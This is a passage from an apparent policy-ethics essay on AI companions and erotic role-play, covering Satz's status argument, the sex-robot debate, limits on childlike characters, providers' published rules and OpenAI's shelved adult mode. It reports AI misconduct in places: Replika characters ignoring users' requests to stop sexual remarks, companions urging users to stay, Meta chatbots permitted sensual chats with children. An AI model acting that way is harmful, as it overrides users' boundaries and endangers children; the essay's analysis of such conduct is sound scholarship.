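2. No comparable custom presents men as a class of people who serve women's sexual needs.
3. Prostitution therefore presents women as men's sexual servants. Satz calls it "a theater of inequality".
4. This image affects how men see women in general and how women see themselves.
5. If it lowers women's standing in this way, prostitution is wrong.

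The fourth step is an empirical claim, and Satz admits that nobody has properly tested it, largely because researchers have studied the women who sell sex much more than the men who buy it. She would like to know, for example, whether men who pay for sex think about women differently than other men do.

Women also serve men in nursing and modelling, so Satz has to explain why prostitution is worse. She points to its stigma and to the violence prostitutes face. Their death rate is about six times that of comparable women. She also cites Scott Anderson's argument that if sex became a job like any other, employers could add it to the duties of other jobs, and women who refused would have fewer jobs to choose from.

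Her conclusion depends on the culture. She thinks prostitution might be no more troubling than many other jobs in a society with different assumptions about men and women. Even in today's culture, she doubts that a ban helps, because American bans leave many women dependent on pimps. She would restrict advertising and recruitment, and stop third parties from brokering sex.

### When the seller is a company

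Much of this doesn't apply to AI companions. Software doesn't need protection from violent customers, and Ruth's flirtatious character doesn't make it harder for a waitress to find a job that doesn't involve sex. The concern about the image of women may still apply. A female character who is always available, never refuses and wants only to please a man is an even clearer image of a sexual servant than a prostitute, since many prostitutes can turn a client down.

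Van Grunsven (2022), in *Anticipating Sex Robots*, quotes the developers of the sex robot Harmony, who call it an "infinitely patient" companion. She also discusses David Levy, an early enthusiast, who predicted that robots would detect friction in a conversation and increase or reduce it to suit their owners.

Suk Gersen notes that the word "robot" comes from a Czech term for a forced worker, and she suggests that servitude disturbs people more in a sexual machine than in a self-driving car. But nearly all software does what its users tell it to. For Satz's argument, it matters whom the software resembles. Ruth's character serves her as faithfully as an AI girlfriend serves a man, yet it would hardly lower the standing of men. Satz similarly thinks prostitution may degrade individual men but not men as a group.

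### How companies design their characters

Muldoon and Parke argue that companies build old ideas about women and racial minorities into their companions. Their theoretical article adapts the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but gets in the way of it. They think companions can be cruel in this sense because users become attached to a product that cannot care for them, the company controls the relationship, and the product may take the place of people who could care. They draw on two Replika advertisements, an image from Replika's app-store page and other researchers' findings. They interviewed no users and took no systematic sample of apps.

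They say many companions fit the "smart wife", Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy's term for technology that is nurturing, always available and averse to conflict. Earlier examples include Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice. They cite a study of male Reddit users who enjoyed "training" their Replika girlfriends and wanted them innocent and sexy, with a little sass. They also cite tests in which companions with female personas behaved more submissively, while those with male personas expressed more anger. They fear men who get used to such partners will expect women to be just as accommodating.

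Some apps offer "exotic" ethnicities as an option. Muldoon and Parke argue that companies use ethnicity as decoration, so that users can enjoy a character's difference without any of the responsibilities of a real relationship. They also discuss a long-standing stereotype of Asian people as efficient, docile and slightly mechanical, which they think makes Asian characters an easy choice for designers of obedient machines.

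The evidence about gender is better than the evidence about race. Much of the evidence about race comes from films, advertisements and virtual influencers, who are invented people used to promote products on social media. One of the few figures comes from Parke, who counted 222 virtual influencers on Instagram and found that only 1.4% appeared white. But Muldoon and Parke's own definition of AI companions excludes virtual influencers. They also treat Replika's display of many skin tones as a way of selling racial identity, although showing only white faces would have drawn a more obvious complaint.

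An audit could test their claim more directly. Researchers could vary a character's sex and ethnicity, change nothing else, and check whether it became more obedient. If it did, the provider would have a fault to correct. A provider can also offer many appearances without linking them to temperaments. For example, it could drop a category such as "submissive Asian girlfriend" and still let a Korean woman create a Korean boyfriend.

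### Women with AI boyfriends

Writers on sex robots usually assume, with some reason, that the customer is a man. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, cites a report that women bought fewer than 10% of Real Dolls, a brand of life-size doll. He also mentions an early survey in which over two thirds of men said they would use a sex robot and almost two thirds of women said they would not.

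Text companions seem to attract a more mixed group. Most of the people Lai and Cheon interviewed about their AI boyfriends were women, and women describe several of the romances in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. Small interview studies can't establish what share of users are women, and not every romance is erotic. But these studies show that a picture of men buying obedient women leaves out a good part of this market.

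This is a problem for the second step of Satz's argument. If the same app sells devoted boyfriends to women and devoted girlfriends to men, something like the missing reciprocal custom now exists. It would also be odd to claim that Ruth's evenings help keep women subordinate.

Even if as many women as men were customers, Satz's concern would partly remain. If the AI girlfriends mostly obeyed and the AI boyfriends mostly gave orders, both men and women would be buying role-play in which men dominate women. The tests in which female personas were more submissive give some reason to suspect this. Yet a woman who asks for a domineering character has chosen the scene and can end it, so in another sense the character is serving her. A provider can't tell from the script alone what she thinks about men and women.

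### The sex-robot debate

Many of these arguments began as arguments about sex robots. In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* (2015), Richardson proposed a campaign against them. Levy had compared buying a sex robot to paying a prostitute, and saw the similarity as a point in the robot's favour. Richardson takes up his comparison and draws the opposite conclusion. She says that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a person, while the seller is treated as a thing, and that the buyer has to switch off his empathy. She quotes one man who said that paying for sex was "like renting a girlfriend or wife". She thinks sex robots would reinforce this way of treating people.

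Levy had also suggested that robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson answers that dolls and vibrators are already on sale, yet the share of men who reported ever paying for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. These figures don't rule out Levy's suggestion, because the share might have risen further without those products.

Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, accuse Richardson of taking a selective view of sex work. They cite research finding that most transactions involve no violence and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other. They add that people may care little about their massage therapist's feelings, but that nobody proposes to ban massage.

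The comparison is also weak because a man who ignores a prostitute's feelings wrongs her, but no one can show that an AI companion has feelings to ignore. Richardson's argument therefore depends on the user's habits carrying over to how he treats people.

Her 2025 book, *Sex Robots: The End of Love*, treats the robots as an extension of pornography, prostitution and child sexual abuse, all of which she thinks treat people as property. In the review *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love*, Caon (2026) finds this convincing about the robots but too sweeping about pornography. Caon cites a comparison in which queer feminist pornography gave women much more sexual agency than other kinds. If pornography can vary this much in the agency it gives women, AI companions can too.

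#### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow imagines a robot that looks like a woman, says no, struggles and accuses its owner of rape when he carries on. The act represents a rape, although no woman has been raped. Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to design a robot for this purpose. It might make real rape more likely, just as advertising makes people more likely to buy a drink. It would express contempt for women even if it changed nobody's behaviour. A person who regularly enjoyed it would also show a cruel and sexist character. He judges the designers more harshly than the users, because building such a machine takes money, teamwork and long deliberation.

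If a sex robot can refuse sex, somebody will use it to stage a rape. A manufacturer might try to avoid this with a robot that always consents, but that robot would demean women by representing a woman who never refuses sex. Sparrow regards the belief that women are always available as part of the culture that excuses rape. He concludes that there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman. A robot that looked like a machine might be acceptable, because sex with it would represent only sex with a machine.

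#### Danaher's replies

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher argued for making it a crime to create or use robots that replicate those acts, even if nobody came to harm. In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), he still accepts that some sex robots would symbolise something ugly, but he no longer thinks this settles the matter. Designers can remove a bad symbol by changing how the robot looks and behaves, and a society can change what a symbol means. He therefore thinks the decision should depend on consequences.

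His example of changed meaning is the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who showed respect for their dead by eating them. The custom spread a fatal brain disease, so the Fore had good reason to find another way to show respect. Danaher suggests that people might likewise have reason to see sex robots differently if the robots did enough good. In *Building better Sex Robots* (2019), he takes feminist pornography as a model and argues that the best response to bad sex robots is to make better ones.

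This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban every sex robot or erotic companion, because most of what Satz and Sparrow object to depends on how these products are designed. It is less convincing as a defence of simulated rape. The Fore had to change their custom because it was killing them, and nobody has a comparable reason to stop seeing simulated rape as contemptuous.

### A character that can say no

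Danaher suggests that a sex robot might sometimes refuse at random, and clearly signal consent when it does not refuse. But if a man asks three times and the character agrees on the third, random refusal could teach him to keep asking after a refusal. A provider could also make money from the refusals by having the character change her mind after he buys her a virtual bracelet, which would put a price on consent.

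A text companion can avoid Sparrow's dilemma in a way that a robot can't. When a robot says no, its body is still there and its owner can carry on. A text scene needs the model to write the next line, so if the character refuses and the user insists, the model can end the story or have her leave the room. She can then refuse without the user being able to use her refusal to stage a rape. The user might still regenerate the reply until she agreed, so the provider would have to make her refusal hold through repeated attempts.

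This would partly answer Satz, because a character who sometimes wants to talk about her sister instead is much less like a servant. A product is demeaning if no female character in it could ever want anything but sex. She doesn't have to refuse Ruth or Colin on any particular evening, since a story in which two adults both want sex is not demeaning.

But the character's consent would still be simulated. Eskens, in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, argues that non-consensual sex with a person differs morally from non-consensual sex with a robot because people and robots differ in moral status. Whether a character says yes or no, her answer doesn't protect anyone or give anyone's permission. The user knows this, so respecting her answer may teach him little about respecting a woman's. A provider can reasonably say that its characters have boundaries, but it shouldn't advertise role-play with them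 as training in consent.

The user's refusal matters more than the character's, because a user can be distressed. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of app-store reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika characters making unwanted sexual remarks and ignoring requests to stop. Providers should make sure their characters respect users' boundaries before giving the characters boundaries of their own.

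### What pornography and games can show

Danaher's 2017 summary of research on pornography gives little support to either side. Many studies found that people who used it were slightly more likely to have disturbing attitudes towards women and to be sexually aggressive, but others found that users had more progressive attitudes. The link with aggression may exist because aggressive men seek out more pornography. Nearly everyone in the field complained about the quality of the evidence. Sparrow describes a similar stalemate over violent video games, despite decades of argument and thousands of studies.

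These studies would probably have revealed a large effect on most users, but they could easily have missed a rare and serious one. Suppose ten million people took up violent sexual role-play and it led one in 100,000 of them to commit an assault they would not otherwise have committed. There would be 100 more assaults, but a trial with 2,000 participants would almost certainly detect none of them. Some people expect role-play to prevent assaults by giving users a harmless outlet, and the trial would also miss a reduction of 100 assaults.

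Role-play also differs from pornography in that the user takes part and helps write what happens. Sparrow considers the argument that interactive representations influence behaviour more, but notes that realism could have the opposite effect, since a realistic victim might put people off, whereas cartoonish violence hides its consequences.

Attitudes are easier to study than crimes. Researchers could recruit adults who already use erotic companions, assign some to characters that always give in and others to characters with wishes of their own, and later ask both groups to judge ambiguous situations involving consent. Ibrahim and colleagues detected a small effect within three weeks in their trial of flattery, so such a trial seems feasible. Danaher wants developers to treat sex robots as a social experiment, releasing them gradually and stopping if serious harm appears. He admits that monitoring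 people's sex lives raises privacy problems.

### Role-play by degrees

Until better evidence exists, a provider has to judge what it offers. Scenes between willing adult characters are the easiest case. Satz's argument gives no reason to refuse one to Ruth or Colin, because she is concerned with a pattern across society. But it does give the provider a reason to review its whole catalogue, including which characters it promotes and how they behave by default.

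Some couples enjoy scenes of domination, in which one partner gives orders and the other obeys. They agree on the scene beforehand and choose a word that will stop it. An AI companion can follow the same practice if the user sets up the scene explicitly and a plain instruction always ends it. The story then shows two adults playing a game they both want. Someone who cares about equality may wish that a man didn't always choose a submissive woman, but the man doesn't owe the company an explanation of his tastes. The company shouldn't steer him towards that choice, though, or make submissiveness the default for female companions.

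Racial humiliation is harder to defend. If a user asks a character to grovel because she is Black, the excitement comes from a real hierarchy that still harms people. That is true even if the character agrees within the story, so a provider has good reason to decline.

An AI companion has no reason to refuse a scene just because it includes sexual violence. A novelist may need a rape in her plot, and a survivor may want to write about what happened to her and give it another ending. Neither is asking the model to present the assault as pleasurable. A woman who imagines someone overpowering her is also in a different position from a man who wants to play the attacker, because she directs the whole scene. Her role-play is closer to staged domination.

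The case for declining is clearest when the user plays the attacker, the character is truly unwilling within the story, and her unwillingness is what makes the scene exciting. Sparrow's objections about contempt and character then apply, and would apply equally to free software on the user's own computer. A company that built and promoted this as a feature would be treating women's refusals as entertainment, which is disrespectful whatever its effects. The user also loses fairly little when a provider declines, because he can still have the staged version. Providers will misjudge some cases, especially when a story that began as a novel gradually stops being one.

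### The gamer's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck observed that most people who play video games see nothing wrong with murdering a character but would be appalled by a game in which the player molests a child. Neither virtual act harms a real person, and real murder is at least as bad as real molestation, so anyone who holds both views must find a moral difference between the two games or give up one of the views. Luck called this the gamer's dilemma. It also applies to a companion that will play a murderous pirate but refuses sexual scenes with a childlike character.

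Sparrow observes that most societies are much quicker to criticise depictions of sexual violence than of other violence, which he calls a striking double standard. Proven effects can't justify the difference, because nobody has good enough evidence about games with either kind of violence. Killing in games feels normal because people are used to it, but that doesn't justify the feeling.

What the player enjoys is a more promising way to distinguish violent from sexual role-play. Someone who shoots a guard in a game usually wants to reach the next room, and would be just as pleased to find the door unguarded. In a sexual scene, the user usually wants the act itself. The same distinction explains why many people who don't mind shooting games would recoil from one that consisted of slowly torturing a prisoner for fun.

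The philosophers Neil Levy and Christopher Bartel base their answer on equality. A child can't take part in sex as an equal, so sexual depictions of children make inequality erotic. They think this also harms women, whose inequality people have often treated as erotic.

Together, these answers suggest that a provider can justifiably refuse a scene if it presents a grave wrong as a source of sexual pleasure and isn't a staged version of something the people involved could agree to. Domination between adults is acceptable because adults can agree to it, and the pirate's murders are acceptable because they aren't there to arouse anyone. A provider can refuse a scene that makes torture and killing sexually exciting even when every character is an adult, so this standard doesn't just reflect more squeamishness about sex than about violence.

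A company that declines to write a scene isn't punishing users, even if they didn't choose their fantasies and will never act on them. Its refusal also doesn't imply that they're dangerous.

### Childlike characters

No real adult and child could ever agree to what a sexual scene with a childlike character depicts, so there is no innocent version for it to represent. Almost every theory of what should not be for sale leads to the same refusal, for different reasons:

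- Brennan and Jaworski's defence of markets doesn't cover it, because they think nobody should have child pornography even for free.
- On Satz's test for noxious markets, even a small increase in abuse would mean extreme harm to children, who have no say in the trade and gain nothing from it.
- Sex with a child is not among the goods that Radin thinks people may properly give each other.
- Expressive objections apply because the service treats children as available for adults' sexual use.
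- Satz's argument about status applies because children depend on adults for protection and can't answer back when adults present them this way.

Only the most permissive view, that adults may have any fiction that harms no identifiable person, would allow it. Even someone who held that view would have to object if the model was trained on material showing the abuse of real children.

Some people defend childlike dolls and robots as an outlet that might prevent abuse. Suk Gersen reports that their effect on abuse remains unclear. Caon calls the evidence for a benefit slim, and cites a 2019 Australian Institute of Criminology paper warning that dolls might desensitise users and make them more likely to offend. Danaher suggests that such robots might help in a therapeutic setting, perhaps alongside psychotherapy. If clinicians thought the idea worth testing, they would need to test it in a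 supervised trial rather than through a monthly subscription.

Users may try to avoid the rule by writing in a character's profile that she is 18, or a 300-year-old elf. Sparrow thinks that what an act represents depends on how other people would understand it, whatever the user says. So if the character looks, talks and behaves like a child, the scene is about a child. By the same reasoning, a small woman with a young face is an adult if everything else about her is adult, and a family story can include children as long as nothing sexual involves them. When the user is a child, the provider should refuse sexual role-play however old the character is.

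## How developers set the limits in practice

OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors without exception, even in fiction, and neither users nor the companies that build apps on its models can switch the ban off. OpenAI's other limits on intimacy are more flexible, and other providers have set quite different ones.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Root rules apply everywhere. System rules also come from OpenAI, but the company can vary them by product or by the user's age, according to the December 2025 version reposted on CSDN. Users and developers can override most of the other rules by asking.

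Six rules in the October 2025 version affect companion services. OpenAI doesn't cite any theory of what should not be for sale, so the last column gives the objection that would best support each rule.

| Rule | Level | Service it limits | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual content involving minors | Root | Role-play with childlike characters | Almost all of them |
| No relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones | Root | Listening, professions of love, appeals to stay | Harm to the user |
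| No unprompted flirtation or undue familiarity | Root | Professions of love, sexual role-play | Weak agency |
| No content that demeans protected groups | Root | Role-play of humiliation | Equality |
| No erotica or non-consensual sex, except in artistic and similar contexts | System | Sexual and violent role-play | Weak agency of the young, equality |
| Preset voices only | System | Imitation of a real person | Personal goods |

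None of these rules reflects the expressive objection. OpenAI doesn't treat payment as a reason to forbid tender words, and a user can explicitly set aside its rule against lying. If Ruth asks for a character who adores her, the character is probably allowed to say so, but the model isn't allowed to start flirting with Colin, who hasn't asked for anything like that. The rule on relationships also ranks above the rule on erotica, so OpenAI could allow erotica for adults without relaxing the rule on relationships.

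The company illustrates the relationship rule with a user who confesses romantic feelings for the model. In the approved reply, the model calls the closeness natural and says it's fine as long as the user doesn't withdraw from real life. In the rejected reply, the model says it feels the same way and adds, "I see you like they never could." When another user feels lonely, the model may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold them.

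A model can check its own wording this way, but it can hardly tell whether a relationship is undermining Colin's desire for human company. He may have stopped ringing his brother because of the app or because of his night shifts. So in practice, a rule about how the app affects someone over months ends up restricting the model's wording.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This might help a model tell Ruth, who set up a flirtation, from Colin, who didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new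 version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rules are therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its exact wording.

### How other providers differ

Anthropic is stricter about sex. Its usage policy bars sexually explicit content, including erotic chat, for adults as well as children. Anthropic leaves dependence more to the model's judgment. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. Under it, Claude may give emotional support but should care whether the person has other support too. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person is, someone people return to because it does them good. That would count against urging users to stay and against listening that displaces their other relationships.

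Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model with good judgment might treat Ruth and Colin differently, as it should. But it is much easier for outsiders to check whether a model flirts first than whether it is good company.

Character.AI hosts characters that its users write, and it prohibits pornographic content. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with characters. The decision fits Satz's concern about weak agency, but it also took away everyday listening, the service that is hardest to object to for someone like Josie.

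Replika and xAI have left more of the choice to adults. Replika is for over-18s and has sold romance and erotic role-play as part of a subscription. This follows the argument for adult choice, but it also makes the character's love depend on payment. xAI's usage policy has prohibited sexualising children and making pornography of real people, but not erotica about invented adults. When xAI launched its companion Ani in July 2025, users could raise her affection score by talking to her, and a higher score unlocked more revealing outfits. This is close to an appeal to stay, because it rewards users with intimacy for spending time with her.

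In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The episode is a good argument for publishing such rules, since nobody outside the company could object to this one until it leaked.

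None of these rules would stop a provider from charging users to keep a companion's memory of them. The companies have written far more about what a character may say than about how they may make money from it.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who verified their age, citing the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". He also called the change just one example of giving adults more freedom, according to Fortune (2025). Critics suspected that the company was trying to increase engagement, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* quotes one expert who called the move "emotional commodification".

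OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* reports that after another delay, a spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that getting the experience right "will take more time". On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

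#### The objections

OpenAI's wellbeing advisory board had unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The advisers feared that explicit conversations would create unhealthy attachments and damage people's mental health, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

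The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes three further problems. Some employees couldn't see how the work served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Some investors thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation. Engineers who trained models on sexual material found the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

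The investors' objection is commercial and gives no moral reason to decline. The engineers' objection is practical, and better filters could remove it. The advisers' objection is the most serious because it would still apply if ChatGPT were free. But it concerns sex combined with an ongoing relationship, and someone who asks for one explicit short story and then leaves hasn't started one. OpenAI could have considered allowing erotic fiction while keeping its limits on romantic attachment, which its own ranking of the rules would have permitted. The separation might not have lasted, since people can turn a story into a relationship by returning to the same characters every night.

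#### Twelve per cent of a hundred million

To keep children out, OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age. According to The Decoder, the software misidentified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, ChatGPT would have treated about 12 million children a week as adults.

Those 12 million children could have got access to erotica, but fewer would have asked for it. If one in ten had tried, that would have been 1.2 million children. LexisNexis puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at the time of the age-prediction rollout at 800 million. Even if the software had recognised every adult correctly, about one in sixty of the accounts it classed as adult would have belonged to a child.

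The Next Web gives a lower error rate of about 10% and describes it as one in ten users. If this means one in ten minors, 10 million would have passed as adults. If it means one in ten of all users, there would have been about 80 million mistakes, and most of them could have been adults classed as children. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether the software is good enough, and a single error rate can hide it.

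OpenAI could raise the level of confidence required for the software to class someone as an adult. Fewer children would get through, but more people like Ruth would have to prove their age. Better accuracy would not solve the problem at this scale either, because a miss rate of 1% would still let through a million children. An adults-only app that checks identity documents and attracts few children could have a higher miss rate and still expose far fewer of them.

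#### Since March 2026

OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). This is reasonable because the evidence on attachment comes mostly from trials lasting a few weeks. But the company should also say which findings would lead it to launch or abandon the feature, since otherwise the research could delay the decision indefinitely.

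As of 6 September 2026, the feature OpenAI had promised adults still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version that limits romantic and sexual chats and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*.

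### The tools and what they cost

Providers can enforce a limit in several ways, some of which require much more from users. Each can mistakenly refuse some users or let through others who should have been stopped.

#### Leaving a feature out

Leaving a feature out is the most restrictive method, because users can't get it back by explaining why they want it. When OpenAI shelved adult mode, it refused every adult who wanted erotica to protect a minority of adults and the children who would have gained access. The method also doesn't stop people who manage to get the same material from a general model.

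Leaving a service out works best when the company would have to build a feature to provide it, such as a button for uploading a former partner's messages or a system that inserts sponsored remarks. Without that feature, users have little to coax out of the companion. Leaving out sponsored remarks also wrongs almost nobody, since hardly anyone wants them.

#### Age checks

Asking for a birth date doesn't burden adults, but it stops only children who answer honestly. Estimating age from behaviour identifies more children but also mistakes some adults for minors. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* mentions complaints from adults whom ChatGPT had classed as minors. They could regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, but some people won't want a record connecting their face to an account they use for romance.

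Developers need to recognise children and also make the limits set for them work. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI says it automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 into the teenage version. Common Sense Media tested that version and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas.

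The two kinds of failure compound. If a provider recognises 88 in 100 children as underage and its rules then work for nine in ten of those, about 79 are protected and 21 are not. Even perfect age estimates would leave ten unprotected.

#### Refusing in conversation

A model can refuse one request and keep talking, so the user loses much less. But it has to judge each request from a few lines of text, so it will sometimes refuse a novelist, a survivor of abuse or a teenager with a question about anatomy. OpenAI counts it as a violation when a model treats a plain question about intercourse as a request for erotica.

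The company also tries not to refuse more than it needs to. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should say that it can't be explicit and then write a milder version. A novelist may find this useless, but many readers will get most of what they wanted.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a man asks whether it is all right to read hardcore erotica with his wife. The model should simply say yes. When he asks why it won't help them write some, it should explain that company policy currently prevents it, admit that the policy may change, and offer help with plot and characters. OpenAI rejects a reply that lectures him about personal growth and one in which he persuades the model to ignore the rule. This is sensible, because he has done nothing wrong and doesn't need a moral justification for the company's caution.

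#### Declining while staying in character

If Colin's lighthouse story with Marta drifts towards something the provider doesn't offer, Marta can blow out the lamp and the next scene can begin at breakfast. The story continues, and Colin hardly notices the limit. Changing the scene this way suits limits on pace and explicitness.

Its weakness is that Colin may not realise there is a limit. He might take the darkness as part of the plot and try again, or conclude that Marta has lost interest in him. OpenAI tells its models not to follow hidden instructions silently if that would mislead the user. By that standard, Marta may change the subject once, but if he keeps asking, he should learn that the company set the limit and that nothing he says to her will change it.

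#### Stepping out of character

Stepping out of character makes the limit clear, and it is the right choice when someone is in danger or seriously asks whether the character is real. It can also hurt the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion transcripts, describes someone who told Replika about a spouse's infidelity. When Replika responded by asking for the user's name, the user angrily demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once".

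Replika wasn't refusing anything in that exchange, but a badly timed disclaimer could feel much like a refusal. If a provider has its model step out of its role whenever a conversation turns sad, it will interrupt many people who only wanted to talk, but if the model waits for an explicit mention of suicide, it will miss people who speak indirectly. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has lost his job, can't pay his rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model has to judge such cases from context, and it should lean towards asking how the person is.

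#### Reminders and time limits

Colin already knows that his companion is software. He may stop reading reminders of this after a week, and so may someone who has started to believe otherwise. Time limits have more effect, but they apply equally to regular overuse and one difficult night. A fixed daily limit would cut off a housebound user in the middle of a good conversation and do nothing for someone who was miserably dependent on ten minutes a day.

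OpenAI lets parents set Quiet Hours, during which a teenager can't use ChatGPT. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) thinks that by releasing the teenage version, the company admits it knows how to make its product less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. This is partly unfair, because adults can reasonably want romantic role-play that a provider should keep from a thirteen-year-old. But Elgan is right about tools that adults might choose for themselves. If Colin wants the app to close at five in the morning, he should be able to set that limit when he is rested and make it hard to undo when he is tired.

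#### Pricing and advertising

Rules on pricing and advertising don't deny the user any service. A flat fee, for example, wouldn't change Marta's dialogue. These rules are the least restrictive tool, but they may do more about dependence than reminders do, because they change what the provider gains from it. They don't address harms unrelated to profit, such as those from a free program that begs its user to stay.

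OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time on the site that does them no good. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because they can't see which versions of a model the company rejected for keeping people talking too long. Publishing the results of tests for this problem would make the commitment more believable, especially now that the company has begun testing advertisements.

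### Measuring how companions behave

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a new test for emotional reliance. The company reported that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI wrote those standards itself, and a relative reduction doesn't show how many bad responses remain. If 10 responses in 100 had fallen short before, between two and four still would.

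Independent researchers have built their own tests. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts a model's replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. A model reinforces companionship if, for example, it agrees with everything the user says or makes itself seem more human. It maintains boundaries if it reminds the user that it is artificial, turns down an emotional role or encourages the user to seek support from people.

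*CompanionBench* (2026) scores replies from 1 to 10, and one of its scales covers boundaries and safety. A reply earns a 10 if it declines warmly, points the user to real help when there is a crisis, and doesn't foster dependence. Promising "I'll always be here" counts against the reply. A reply gets a 1 if it misses a crisis, encourages dependence, or refuses coldly with something like "I'm just an AI, please consult a professional".

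The two tests could therefore score the same sentence differently. A curt reminder that the model is artificial counts as maintaining a boundary in *INTIMA* but can earn the lowest mark in *CompanionBench*. *CompanionBench* is right that the manner of a refusal matters. But a stiff reply to a request for a bedtime promise is a much smaller failure than overlooking a suicidal user, and if both get a 1, a provider can't tell from the score which problem it has. Reporting wrongful refusals and missed cases separately would be more useful, because most of the tools reduce one by increasing the other.

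Both tests also measure only what a model says, so a good score doesn't show that users are better off. A provider's companion could score well on warmth and boundaries even if somebody talks to it for six hours a night. The farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues had the same limit, though their later experiments did measure how people reacted.

### Declining after a bond has formed

A refusal that only deprives a new user of a feature can feel like a rejection to someone who has used the companion for a year. Fortune reports that users grieved when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, as Replika users had after that app's 2023 change, and that they started a petition. A provider that stops offering romance therefore has to consider the people who took it up while it was being sold.

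A developer can close the service to new users first and give existing users notice, with time to write an ending. But notice gives a harmfully dependent user several more weeks of the service that is harming him, and the deadline may make him cling to it harder. For ordinary romance between adults, notice is probably still better than having the companion change overnight.

When a company sets a new limit, it shouldn't make the character take the blame. If Ruth's companion tells her that he no longer feels the same way, she will look for something she did wrong, although the company made the decision. He can tell her that the company has changed what he may do, and he can still remember details of her life, such as her sister's name.

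OpenAI's 2026 revision removed much of its detailed guidance on style, including passages about kindness and loving humanity. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because kindness and love for humanity are more than style. He is right about refusals, since the wording of a refusal can affect whether a lonely person feels ashamed for having asked, even when the rule is the same.

Age-estimation software can cause the same shock by accident. Suppose it classifies Ruth as sixteen. According to CW Pakistan, OpenAI's rules for teenagers don't allow the model to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, even in fiction. On a service with similar rules, her character would suddenly stop acting as her partner. The provider could ask for proof of age before changing a long-standing relationship, but if the user really is sixteen, waiting would let a romance with a child continue. A reasonable compromise would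 be to suspend the sexual and romantic parts immediately, explain why in the company's voice, and keep the character's name, memory and ordinary friendliness until the user has had a chance to respond.

### A promise of exclusivity

Denise, a school cook, has talked to a companion called Tomas most evenings for two years. One night she asks him to promise that she is the only one and that he will never be like this with anybody else.

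Such requests may be uncommon. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports claims of exclusivity, in which users treated the AI as the only one who could meet their needs, in five transcripts, or 6.9%. Those five contained 16 such claims, so the people who made them tended to return to the subject. Denise wants something slightly different, a vow from Tomas, but a provider should expect her to ask again too.

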